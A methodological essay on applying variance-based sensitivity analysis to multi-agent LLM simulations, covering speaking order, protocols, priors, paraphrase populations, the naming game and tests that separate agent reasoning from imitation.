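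| Outcome | Activation rule alone | Alone or in combination with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of opinion clusters | 2% | 8% |
| Size of the largest cluster | 2% | 5% |
| Number of clusters with fewer than five agents | 3% | 19% |
| Number of extremists | 4% | 12% |

Most of the rule's effect on the number of small clusters comes from interactions with other inputs, which its first-order index leaves out. All four rows describe the same model and settings, so the differences between them also show how much the choice of outcome matters.

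In *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics*, Weimer, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that opinion modellers had used many different schedules and rarely justified them. To show the risk, they steered their own models toward low opinions by changing only the order in which agents acted. Two mechanisms made this possible. The first favours the speakers an agent hears last. If an agent hears n others in turn, moves the same fraction of the way toward each, and ends with a weight of 1 − μ on its original opinion, the last speaker has (1 − μ)^(1/n − 1) times as much influence on it as the first. With two speakers and μ = 0.5, that is 1.4 times as much. The second mechanism favours early speakers, because the agents they persuade go on to persuade others. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether the first or last speaker in a group of language models has more influence.

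### How much the first speaker matters

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured the effect of speaking order in debates over multiple-choice questions. Each group had two agents running a weaker model and one running a stronger model. The study used ten such pairings, drawn from seven models, and about 800 questions from four benchmarks. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the strong agent either first or last. The group's answer was the majority of the agents' last answers.

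To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also asked each model the questions separately. They kept the questions on which the two models disagreed and the group chose one of their answers, about 45% of the total. The group chose the strong agent's answer in 58.83% of these cases when that agent spoke last and in 79.84% when it spoke first. Group accuracy over all questions rose much less, from 66.43% to 68.78%.

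To convert the 21-point difference in influence into a share of variance, let the outcome be 1 if the strong agent prevails and 0 if it doesn't, and assume both orders are equally likely. The variance of the outcome is then p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of ones across both orders.

- Overall proportion: (0.588 + 0.798) / 2 = 0.693
- Total variance: 0.693 × 0.307 = 0.213
- Variance between the two orders: (0.210 / 2)² = 0.011
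- Share for speaking order: 0.011 / 0.213 = 0.05

Speaking order thus accounts for about 5% of the variance. This is approximate because the published percentages are averages over pairings and benchmarks with different numbers of disagreements. The same calculation for accuracy gives 0.06%, about one-eightieth as much.

The larger effect on influence is compatible with the smaller effect on accuracy. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions means that the order changed whose answer won on roughly nine questions in a hundred. The net gain in correct answers was only about two in a hundred, so in most of these cases the switch must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or gains and losses must have cancelled. Influence is the relevant outcome for claims that order determines who leads a debate, while claims that order makes a group's answers worse should be judged on accuracy, where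 the effect is small.

Speaking order accounts for only 5% of the variance despite its 21-point effect because a single debate can go either way under both orders, depending on the question and the models. Averaging over questions removes much of this variation. When the strong agent speaks last, the percentage of disagreements it wins has a standard deviation of about 18 points across the 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. If the spread is similar when it speaks first, speaking order accounts for 10.5² / (10.5² + 18²), or about a quarter, of the variance in this percentage. A report of an index should therefore state whether the outcome comes from one debate or from an average over many.

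The benefit of speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points for every percentage point by which the strong model, tested separately, was more accurate than the weak one. This gap averaged 21 points, so speaking order would matter more in a group of nearly equal models. Xu and colleagues found no such trend for the effect on accuracy.

The strong agent never spoke between the weak ones, so the result combines any benefit of opening the debate with any disadvantage of facing two earlier answers from the same model. Shuffling all three agents would help to separate these effects. Xu and colleagues also mention an experiment that rearranged independently written viewpoints inside a prompt, where the later ones had more influence. Speaking order is different from the order of viewpoints in a prompt, so an experimenter should vary the two separately.

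Xu and colleagues then gave some agents a personality. When the strong agent spoke last, a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. This suggests that the order effect depends partly on how readily agents give way. But they tested the personalities only with the strong agent last, so we cannot estimate from their data how much of the variance comes from the interaction between personality and order. An order effect alone also does not prove that agents ignored the arguments, since order can affect even ideal reasoners.

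### Comparing whole protocols

Many experiments compare complete protocols instead of separate factors. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran more than 20,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents and compared four protocols directly in a pilot with eight agents based on GPT-4.1-mini. Another language model scored the quality of the work.

| Protocol | When agents act | What they can see | Mean quality |
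|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent plans, then the others work in parallel | The coordinator's assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | One after another | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Two simultaneous rounds | The roles that others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | All at once | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Dochkina writes that protocol choice "explains 44% of quality variation". The 44% is the relative gap between the best and worst mean scores (0.724 / 0.503 = 1.44), not a share of variance. This gap depends on where the scale begins, and the judge's lowest possible score is 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from every score, so that the scale starts at zero, would widen the gap to 87% (0.474 / 0.253 = 1.87) but leave the share of variance the same.

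The paper gives enough information for a rough estimate of that share. It reports a Cohen's d of 1.86 between the Sequential and Shared protocols, so their averages lie 1.86 standard deviations apart. For two equally likely settings, the share of variance is d² / (d² + 4), or 46%. The similarity to 44% is a coincidence. The share would be about 38% if all four protocols were equally likely and equally variable, and about 11% with only the Coordinator and Sequential protocols.

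The paper's comparison between protocols and models has the same problem. Dochkina puts the effect of choosing between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 under one protocol at about 14%, although the reported scores, 0.875 and 0.800, differ by only 9%. In another part of the study, with different protocols and four models, the best model scored 174% above the worst. Whether protocol or model matters more thus depends on which protocols and models the experimenter includes, and a fair comparison would vary both in the same set of runs.

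Using a language model as judge adds another uncertainty. Dochkina notes that such judges may give long answers higher scores. If one protocol leads to longer answers, this bias would be counted as an effect of the protocol. Scoring a sample by hand, as Dochkina plans to do, would help detect this.

The Sequential protocol's advantage over the Coordinator recurred in three stronger models, at 12 to 14%, so it is probably not peculiar to the pilot. Its cause is harder to identify, because the Sequential and Shared protocols differ both in whether agents act in turn and in whether they see finished work or old role lists. Dochkina attributes the advantage to the finished work. One could test this by keeping the agents in sequence and showing some groups the finished work, others only the intended roles, and others only the old role lists. If quality fell to the level of the Shared protocol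 without the finished work, then what agents can see would explain the advantage, and taking turns would matter only because it makes that work available.

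## Varying prompts, initial information and priors

An agent learns about its task from a prompt, and the model already has tendencies before it reads that prompt. Researchers use the word "prior" for at least four parts of this setup. If one factor called "the prompt" changes all four at once, its sensitivity index is as hard to interpret as that of a single factor called "scheduling".

### Four things called a prior

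| What researchers call a prior | Example in the committee | What the experimenter can sample |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency from training | The model picks A when asked alone and without notes | The language model, and which option carries the label A |
| A persona's stated leaning | "You have favoured B for years" | Each agent's leaning, or the number of agents that lean toward A |
| Initial information | The notes about A and B | The direction and strength of the evidence, and who holds it |
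| Wording and format | The same persona and notes as prose or as bullet points | A defined population of paraphrases |

Strictly, only the training tendency and the stated leaning are priors. An agent that follows its notes is using evidence, so an experimenter who counts the notes as a prior may mistake reasoning for bias. The prompt's wording carries the other three factors and can also shift a vote by itself.

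Some published designs keep these parts separate. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) defines each agent by its language model, the part of the evidence it sees, and a starting stance of yes or no. An experimenter can therefore give an agent evidence for yes and a starting stance of no, then see which one its vote follows. The prompt template in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) has a separate slot for the agent's initial belief. For some agents, called "firm", it also includes a sentence saying that they more readily believe information that supports their beliefs. That sentence changes how agents use evidence, so it should be a separate factor from the initial belief.

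**Models.** Experimenters can't directly set the tendencies a model learned in training, but they can vary the model. The sensitivity index for model choice then covers the effects of everything that differs between the models, including their providers' default settings. The analysis can treat the models as a fixed list, so that its conclusions apply only to them, or as a random sample from a larger population. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats models as a fixed list because researchers usually choose them on purpose. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends treating them as a random sample if the conclusion is meant to hold for competent models in general. Such a sample has to be large. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models and limited its conclusions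 to those six.

**Labels.** Suppose the committee is choosing between a new clinic and a new library, and the model tends to pick whichever option is labeled A. If the clinic is always labeled A, the committee will seem to prefer clinics. The experimenter can instead assign the labels at random in each run and record whether the clinic won. A committee that follows the label then chooses the clinic in half the runs, and the labels have an index of 1, whereas a committee that prefers the clinic chooses it under either label. The recorded outcome has to be the project chosen and not its letter, because a committee that always votes for "A" would otherwise produce no variance. The order in which the prompt lists the options should also be randomized, as a separate factor.

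The evidence needs at least two versions, one set of notes favoring the clinic and one favoring the library. Using five levels, from strongly for the clinic to strongly for the library, also shows how much evidence it takes to outweigh a prior. The balanced middle level is especially useful because a committee that reliably picks the clinic from balanced notes must be following something other than the evidence.

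### Paraphrases that ask the same thing

An index for "wording" means little unless the report states which wordings the experimenter sampled. The paraphrases should be exchangeable, meaning that they all make the same request and that nobody has a reason, before the runs, to expect a particular one to push the outcome in a particular direction. Messing requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives the example of a paraphrase that adds a criterion, which it calls "a different instrument, not a different prompt".

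For the committee, "Vote for the better option" and "Choose the option you think is better" are exchangeable. "Choose the safer option" adds a criterion, and "Think step by step, then vote" changes the level of reasoning. The experimenter can vary the criterion and the level of reasoning too, but as separate, named factors. If the experimenter lists these prompts as paraphrases, the index for wording will include the effects of those changes.

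The experimenter can write down what must stay constant, generate a few dozen candidate paraphrases, and have readers who have not seen any results remove those that break the rule. The program then draws a paraphrase for each run. It should use each one in several runs to separate the effect of the wording from run-to-run noise. Layout can be part of the population of paraphrases or a separate factor, and Ye and colleagues' result on persona layouts is a good reason to vary it. Some parts of a prompt cannot vary separately, which creates dependent factors.

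### Measuring a prior before the agents interact

Asking each agent the question before it reads any messages measures its prior directly. Models sample their replies, so one answer is not enough. For a choice between two options, the 95% margin of error with n answers is at most about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 answers and 1 point for 10,000.

It helps to query the model in three stages. Its answer without a persona or notes shows its tendency from training. The change after adding the persona shows the effect of the stated leaning, and the further change after adding the notes shows the effect of the evidence before any discussion. The experimenter should repeat all three stages for each wording and each assignment of labels.

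The questions should go to a separate copy of the agent so that the answers do not enter its memory, because reminding agents of their beliefs can change how much weight they give their own opinion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) used five agents that differed only in their assigned stance, and in one condition the prompt reminded them of their initial beliefs. The reminder reduced this weight from about one third to one fifth in one model, but increased it in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large.

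Measuring agents' priors can change how a simulation is interpreted. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents built from survey records discussed whether to resume a construction project. Before they received any information, the share in favour ranged from 29% to 89%. When the study replaced the discussion with "sealed monologues", the final shares differed from those after discussion by at most 9 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the final opinions might have attributed the initial differences to the discussion.

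But a group's beliefs can move outside the range of its agents' priors. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), three agents first answered a diagnostic question alone and then discussed it. The probability they assigned to the correct diagnosis rose above the highest that any of them had started with. This can't happen in classical opinion models in which agents only average one another's views.

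### What single-agent studies measure

The most detailed split of variance between prompts and models comes from a study of single models. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and sampled 100 replies for each combination of model and prompt. A program scored each reply for originality and counted its ideas (fluency).

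| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

Because the design is nearly balanced, the first two rows estimate first-order indices. For originality, the prompt's total index is about 48%. The ranking of the factors again depends on the choice of outcome, as the difference between the columns shows.

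The 36% share for prompts reflects differences in strategy rather than paraphrasing. Six of the ten prompts were the baseline and five different strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The other four were minor variations, including a rewording and a version with typing errors, and they scored about the same as the baseline. Testing only the minor variations would have produced a much smaller share for prompts.

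Messing reports far lower figures for wording, under 0.5% in a safety benchmark and 2.7% in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. These are shares of the uncertainty in a score averaged over many questions, where the variation between repeated samples has largely cancelled out, so they cannot be compared with shares of the variance in single replies.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), 12 models answered ten questions from international surveys of values. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviation from repeated sampling to the standard deviation from prompt wording, and compared the sum with the spread between models. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a cultural map, about as far as some countries are from one another, but moved another by only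 0.11. (Standard deviations do not add up the way variances do, so this ratio cannot be converted directly into a Sobol index.)

None of these shares of variance carries over to a group. Suppose a single agent votes for A with probability 0.45 under one wording and 0.55 under another. If the two wordings are equally likely, they account for 1% of the variance in the agent's vote. In a group of 101 agents that vote independently, the majority chooses A with probability 0.16 under the first wording and 0.84 under the second, so the wordings account for nearly half the variance in the group's choice. If both wordings put an agent's probability well above 0.5, a large group chooses A almost every time, and there is hardly any variance to attribute. Influence between agents, which these examples leave out, can change the result much more.

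### The naming game

In the naming game, agents try to agree on a name without central coordination. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents running on the same model play this game. At each step, the program pairs two agents at random. Both pick a name from a list, which the program shuffles each time. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five interactions. Its prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a population.

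The agent populations settled on a single name with all four models tested. When the names were Q and M, an agent with an empty memory chose each about half the time, so it appeared to have no prior. But the populations settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to the agents' memories. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a name that had just matched and nearly always switched after a mismatch. After playing M against one partner's Q and then Q against another partner's M, it chose M with a probability of 0.85. When the two names were exchanged throughout this history, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.45. If the names were interchangeable to the model, the two probabilities would be equal. Testing only an agent's first choice, before it has any memories,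 therefore cannot reveal this kind of prior. Experimenters also need to test agents with different memories, and to repeat each test with the names exchanged.

With two names and a memory of five interactions, this game has only 1,365 possible histories, so one can query a model on every one. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced live calls with choice probabilities extracted from four models, and the results closely matched those of direct simulation. The possible histories of a committee that writes free text cannot be listed in full this way.

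Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected to the claim that the conventions emerge spontaneously. First, they noted that a rule in the program reduces an agent's list of names to the one that last matched, which makes further matches on that name more likely. Second, they suspected data leakage, since the models may know the game from their training. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognized a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. If the agents relied on this knowledge, their behaviour would look the same as if the convention had emerged spontaneously.

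Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the rule about matched names is part of the standard game and treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M wins. To address the leakage claim, they asked the models whether they faced one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. The textbook advice for two players, to stick with the first successful name, would hinder agreement in a population because different pairs start with different names. They also cited experiments in which a few agents that always played the other name overturned an established convention. Llama 3.1 populations switched from an established agreement on Q to M even without such agents.

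The reply is convincing about which name wins, because even if a textbook predicts convergence, it does not predict convergence on M or that the strength of this preference will differ between models. The reply is weaker on convergence itself, because a model trained on text about coordination games would also have learned to switch when its partners keep choosing another name. The experiments with committed agents therefore rule out a fixed script but not the use of textbook knowledge. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) still describes the leakage objection as unanswered. A variance analysis can't settle it if every model recognizes the game in every run, because recognition then never varies.

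### Agents that recognize the experiment

Models also often recognise experiments other than the naming game. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, gave five models the instructions from 34 published simulations and asked what each simulation was meant to study. The models were right in 47.6% of cases. They also judged that 65.3% of the instructions steered the agents unnecessarily. Human experts disagreed with some of these judgements because the models often counted ordinary personality traits as steering.

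Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the experiments. One concerned social balance, the theory that friendships and enmities settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original, each agent received the full list of who liked whom, and some agents named the theory in their reasoning. In the new version, three agents had to infer their relationships from a discussion, and the share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. When the researchers tested each change separately, concealing the purpose of the experiment had the largest effect, and letting the agents interact had almost none.

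The new version also withheld information that agents need to form balanced relationships, so the fall does not measure the effect of recognition alone. A stricter design would keep the information the same and vary only the cover story. The experimenter could then check that the cover stories work by asking a separate copy of each agent what the experiment is about. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out, however, that an agent that recognizes an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it acts.

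Another rerun shows the difference between steering and paraphrasing. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, the proportion of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. They also changed five words in each version of the prompt without changing its meaning. This changed the overall level of belief slightly, but the gap between the versions remained.

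### One changed instruction

In *ODD+LLM*, which proposes a standard for describing LLM-agent simulations, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game from its published description. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the original models, and the names Q and M. They compared a baseline with seven variants that each changed one detail, running each version 20 times.

| Version | M chosen with empty memory | Runs that settled on M |
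|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Memory written as a narrative | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Memory written as JSON (a data format) | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Oldest interaction listed first | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Score counted over the whole game | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Agent addressed as a player | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| All agents paired in each round | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Different handling of unreadable replies | 0.66 | 0.35 |

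The original prompt asks the model to advise a player from outside the game. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, M won all 20 runs, and the agents converged about three times as fast. Results for the other variants were within the noise of the baseline.

If all eight versions are equally likely, the choice of version accounts for 18% of the variance in whether M wins. Without the version that addresses the agent as a player, the share falls to 3%. Chance alone would produce about 4% with seven identical versions and 20 runs each, so there is no sign that any of the other details matters. However, 20 runs per version could easily miss a moderate effect. The version that addresses the agent as a player also fails the test of exchangeability, because advising a player and being one are different tasks. An analyst who treated it as a paraphrase would have mistaken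 the effect of the agent's role for an effect of wording.

The measured priors did not predict these outcomes. An agent with an empty memory favoured M in the baseline, yet most baseline runs ended with Q, though with 20 runs this could be chance. Addressing the agent as a player reduced its initial preference for M but made M win every time. Downes and colleagues also queried agents with two remembered interactions, using the same mirrored histories as the original study. With these histories, agents favoured M in the baseline and Q in the version where M always won. An experimenter should therefore measure priors to learn the agents' initial preferences, but still needs to run the simulation to learn which option the group settles on.

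Downes and colleagues changed one detail at a time, so their results don't show whether the other details would matter more or less for agents addressed as players. If M won every run anyway, any effect of those details would be hard to see.

### When every run ends the same way

Suppose an experimenter addresses the agents as players and varies the memory format, the pairing rule and the handling of unreadable replies. If M wins every run, the variance of the outcome is zero, and each Sobol index is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than zero. Something the experimenter kept constant determined the result. The result does not show that the three factors are unimportant in general, or that the agents reasoned their way to M.

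Nearly constant outcomes are also a problem. If Q wins one run in 200, all the variance comes from that run, and the estimated indices mostly reflect its particular settings. Even if M wins all 20 of 20 runs, the outcome may not be certain, because Q could still have a probability of winning of up to about 16%.

To expose a prior of this kind, the experimenter has to vary what carries it. In the naming game, that can be the names. Call the two options 1 and 2, let a coin decide for each run which of them has the name M, and use as the outcome whether option 1 won. If M wins with probability p, option 1 wins with probability p when its name is M and 1 − p when its name is Q. Overall it wins half the time, so the variance is 1/4, and the share for the name is

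(p − ½)² / ¼ = (2p − 1)²

The naming game needs no new runs for this, because its options differ only in their names. For the clinic and the library, the program has to swap the labels in the actual prompts. For the original results of Flint Ashery and colleagues, the formula gives the following shares.

| Model | Runs won by M, out of 40 | Variance of "M won" | Share for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
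| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The outcome "M won" has no variance for the two Llama 3 models, but when the names are randomized, the name accounts for all of the variance in their outcomes. If each outcome were a fair coin flip, the name's average share of the variance would be 0.025 over 40 runs, and the result for Claude could still be chance. The choice of names also matters. With F and J instead of Q and M, Llama 3 populations settled on F in only 24 of 40 runs, which is compatible with no preference.

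Varying the model also exposes the prior. If each run uses one of the four models, chosen with equal probability, the model accounts for about 21% of the variance in whether M wins. An experimenter who sampled only the two Llama 3 models would have found no variance in the outcome, and so no effect of any factor.

Group size can also determine whether there is any variance. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) continues the naming game research by the same team. According to the summary in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), interaction can strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where the agents had none. Above a certain group size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This threshold ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with ten agents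 may therefore show variance that disappears in the full simulation.

The opposite case is a game in which no name has an advantage, such as the one in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026). If chance early in the run determines the winner, the outcome has the maximum possible variance, but all of it is run-to-run noise, so every factor has an index near zero. Reporting the mean and variance of the outcome before any indices helps to distinguish these cases.

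## Testing for reasoning when reasoning is not an input

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance among the inputs that the experimenter varies, such as speaking order, personas and notes. Agent reasoning has no share of its own because it is part of the process that turns those inputs into a vote. If speaking order accounts for 80% of the variance, the remaining 20% is not the share of reasoning. Nor does the 80% show that the agents failed to reason, since speaking order affects the vote through that same process.

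Suppose one committee votes after weighing its notes carefully, and another looks up its votes in a table that the experimenter filled in by watching the first. Both produce the same votes from the same inputs, so every sensitivity index is the same for both, although only the first committee reasons. More runs of the same kind cannot show which one reasons. The experimenter has to find inputs for which reasoning and the alternatives would lead to different votes, or replace the agents and see what changes.

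### Ideal reasoners can depend entirely on speaking order

Following the crowd can be the result of thinking, so a large order effect doesn't prove that agents are copying one another without thinking. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, a person who has seen earlier choices does best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani et al. call this "entirely rational", even for people who place no value on conformity.

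Suppose a committee of five agents has to find out which of two options, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be better at the start. Each agent has a private signal that is right more often than not, and all the signals are equally reliable. Three favour A and two favour B. The agents choose in random order, and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Every agent picks the option that is more probably the better one given all it knows, and follows its own signal when the two are equally probable. Since the signals are equally reliable, one for A cancels one for B, so an agent only has to count its own signal and those it can infer from earlier choices.

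1. The first agent follows its signal.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first choice, the agent makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the agent follows its own. Its choice therefore reveals its signal in both cases.
3. If the first two agents chose A, the third agent knows of two signals for A. Even if its own signal favours B, A is still ahead by one, so it chooses A. Its choice tells the others nothing new, and the fourth and fifth agents choose A for the same reason.
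4. If the first two choices differ, they cancel, and the third agent is in the position of the first.

Three A signals and two B signals can fall in ten orders, all equally likely.

| Order of the signals | Number of orders | What the agents choose | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two favour A | 3 | All choose A | 1.0 |
| The first two favour B | 1 | All choose B | 0 |
| The first two differ, the next two favour A | 2 | The last agent ignores its B signal | 0.8 |
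| The first two differ, the next two differ | 4 | All follow their own signals | 0.6 |

The mean share is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.70. The variance is 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.082. Only the speaking order varies, so it accounts for all of the variance. In one order out of ten, the whole committee picks the option that the combined signals count against, even though every agent makes the best possible use of what it knows.

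Ties follow the rule in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025). Bikhchandani and colleagues have an indifferent agent toss a coin instead, which would add some run-to-run noise. According to the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), ties are only a convenience for teaching, and small changes that remove them lead to similar results.

Other kinds of agents can have the same index for speaking order, or none at all. The last column of the next table adds a second factor. In half of the runs, the experimenter reverses every signal, so that three favour B.

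| Agents | Mean share choosing A | Variance | Index of order, signals fixed | First-order index of evidence, signals reversed in half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoners who see earlier choices | 0.70 | 0.082 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ideal reasoners who also see earlier signals | 0.72 | 0.034 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Agents that copy the first speaker | 0.60 | 0.240 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Agents that follow their own signals | 0.60 | 0 | Undefined | 1 |

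With fixed signals, the index of order cannot distinguish the ideal reasoners from the imitators. Only agents that fail to use one another's information show no order effect. Showing the ideal reasoners the earlier signals as well as the choices cuts the variance by more than half, so a large part of their dependence on order comes from the protocol.

Varying the evidence separates the imitators from the others, but it doesn't rank the agents by how well they reason, because the agents that ignore one another have the highest index. It also lowers the first-order index of order from 1 to 0, because for any order of agents, reversing every signal reverses every choice, so the average share is always 0.5. The total index of order is 0.67 for the ideal reasoners.

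Economists faced this problem when they tested cascades on people. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid volunteers to guess which of two urns a series of private draws came from. Cascades often formed, which they took as support for the theory. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, put three cascade problems into the final exam of an economics course, with 21 students working on each. In two of the problems, the correct answer went against the student's own signal, and no student gave the correct argument in either. Across all three problems, 53% of the answers agreed with ideal reasoning, while 71% agreed with the simple rule "follow your own signal".

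Huck and Oechssler also selected 79 harder decisions from Anderson and Holt's data, in which simply counting signals gives the wrong answer. Ideal reasoning fitted 39 of them and the simple rule fitted 52. Most of the other decisions were too easy to tell the rules apart. Similarly, a simulated committee can't be used to tell reasoning from imitation if a reasoner and an imitator would vote the same way in every run.

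### Inputs that a reasoner should use or ignore

The experimenter can build the distinction into the factors by varying two kinds of input in the same runs: those relevant to a good decision, such as the payoffs and the quality of the evidence, and those irrelevant to it, such as the layout of the notes or which option carries the label A. If agents use content, the relevant inputs should have a large total index and the irrelevant ones an index near zero. Speaking order doesn't belong in either group, because ideal reasoners may respond to it.

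The protocol can still use an order effect to test whether agents reason or imitate. In half of the runs, the prompt could truthfully state that the earlier speakers had no notes and voted at random. An ideal reasoner would then ignore their votes, and the order effect would vanish, whereas an imitator would copy them as before.

An index has no sign, so a committee that always chose the option its notes argued against would have the same index for evidence as one that followed them. The report should therefore also give the average outcome for each setting. Agents may also respond to something that merely accompanies good evidence. If the favourable notes mention A more often, an agent that counts mentions will seem to weigh arguments. Using notes of equal length with equal numbers of mentions avoids this.

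*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) used four agents, who played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. The study varied whether the agents received a persona describing their motives, and whether they saw a table of everyone's payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions. Without the table, they had to infer the incentives from a story. Four small open models played 53 scenarios, five times under each condition.

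The outcome was whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In 12 scenarios, polluting and doing nothing about it was an equilibrium, and cooperating to protect the environment was not. In these scenarios, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached an equilibrium at the following rates.

| | Payoff table hidden | Payoff table visible |
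|---|---|---|
| With personas | about 0% | about 0% |
| Without personas | about 0% | 90% |

If all four conditions are equally likely, the persona by itself accounts for one third of the variance in these rates, the payoff table by itself for another third, and their interaction for the remaining third. An experimenter who started with personas and a hidden payoff table and changed one factor at a time would have found no effect of either.

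The other 41 scenarios cast doubt on whether the 90% shows that the model reasoned about payoffs once the persona was removed. In those scenarios, environmental cooperation was an equilibrium, and without personas Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when the table was hidden but in only 16.6% when it was visible. A model that worked out its best choice from the table should have done well in both kinds of scenario, although even good players can fail to coordinate when a game has several equilibria. Seeing the table may simply have made the model more likely to choose selfish actions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached an equilibrium in the 12 scenarios, whatever information they were given.

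The study varied whether agents could see the payoffs, but it did not vary the payoffs alone. The two kinds of scenario differ in both payoffs and story. A sharper test would keep the story and the table layout, change only the numbers so that the equilibrium moves, and check whether the agents' choices move with it.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the personas, which led to 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average. Some of these differences may be run-to-run noise. The versions were also not all exchangeable paraphrases, since some changed how strongly the prompt stressed payoffs.

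Varying the quality of evidence is a harder test than varying its direction, because an agent can follow notes without checking them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a quantity, and asked for a single estimate. One source described a plausible method and gave statistics that were either valid or impossible. In one scenario, the impossible version had a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. A score measured that source's influence, from 0 if the model sided with the other sources to 1 if it adopted that source's figure.

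When the source stood alone against the others, its influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, so the sensitivity index for the validity of the statistics would be near zero. The model identified the impossible margin every time when asked to review only that claim. In the chat, however, it questioned the margin in only 15% of its written reasoning, and still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases. A transcript that mentions a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw affected the decision.

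Pradhan and Goley then gave six models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that the checklist produced only blanket scepticism, because no model came to distrust impossible statistics while keeping its trust in valid ones. But in their figures, the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. This is an interaction between the checklist and the quality of the evidence that would be missed by looking only at whether trust rose or fell.

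### Switching off the thinking mode

An agent-type control replaces the reasoning agents with simpler ones and keeps the schedule, protocol, notes and outcome measure the same. If the results stay the same, reasoning was not necessary to produce them. How much this shows depends on what the simpler agents lack.

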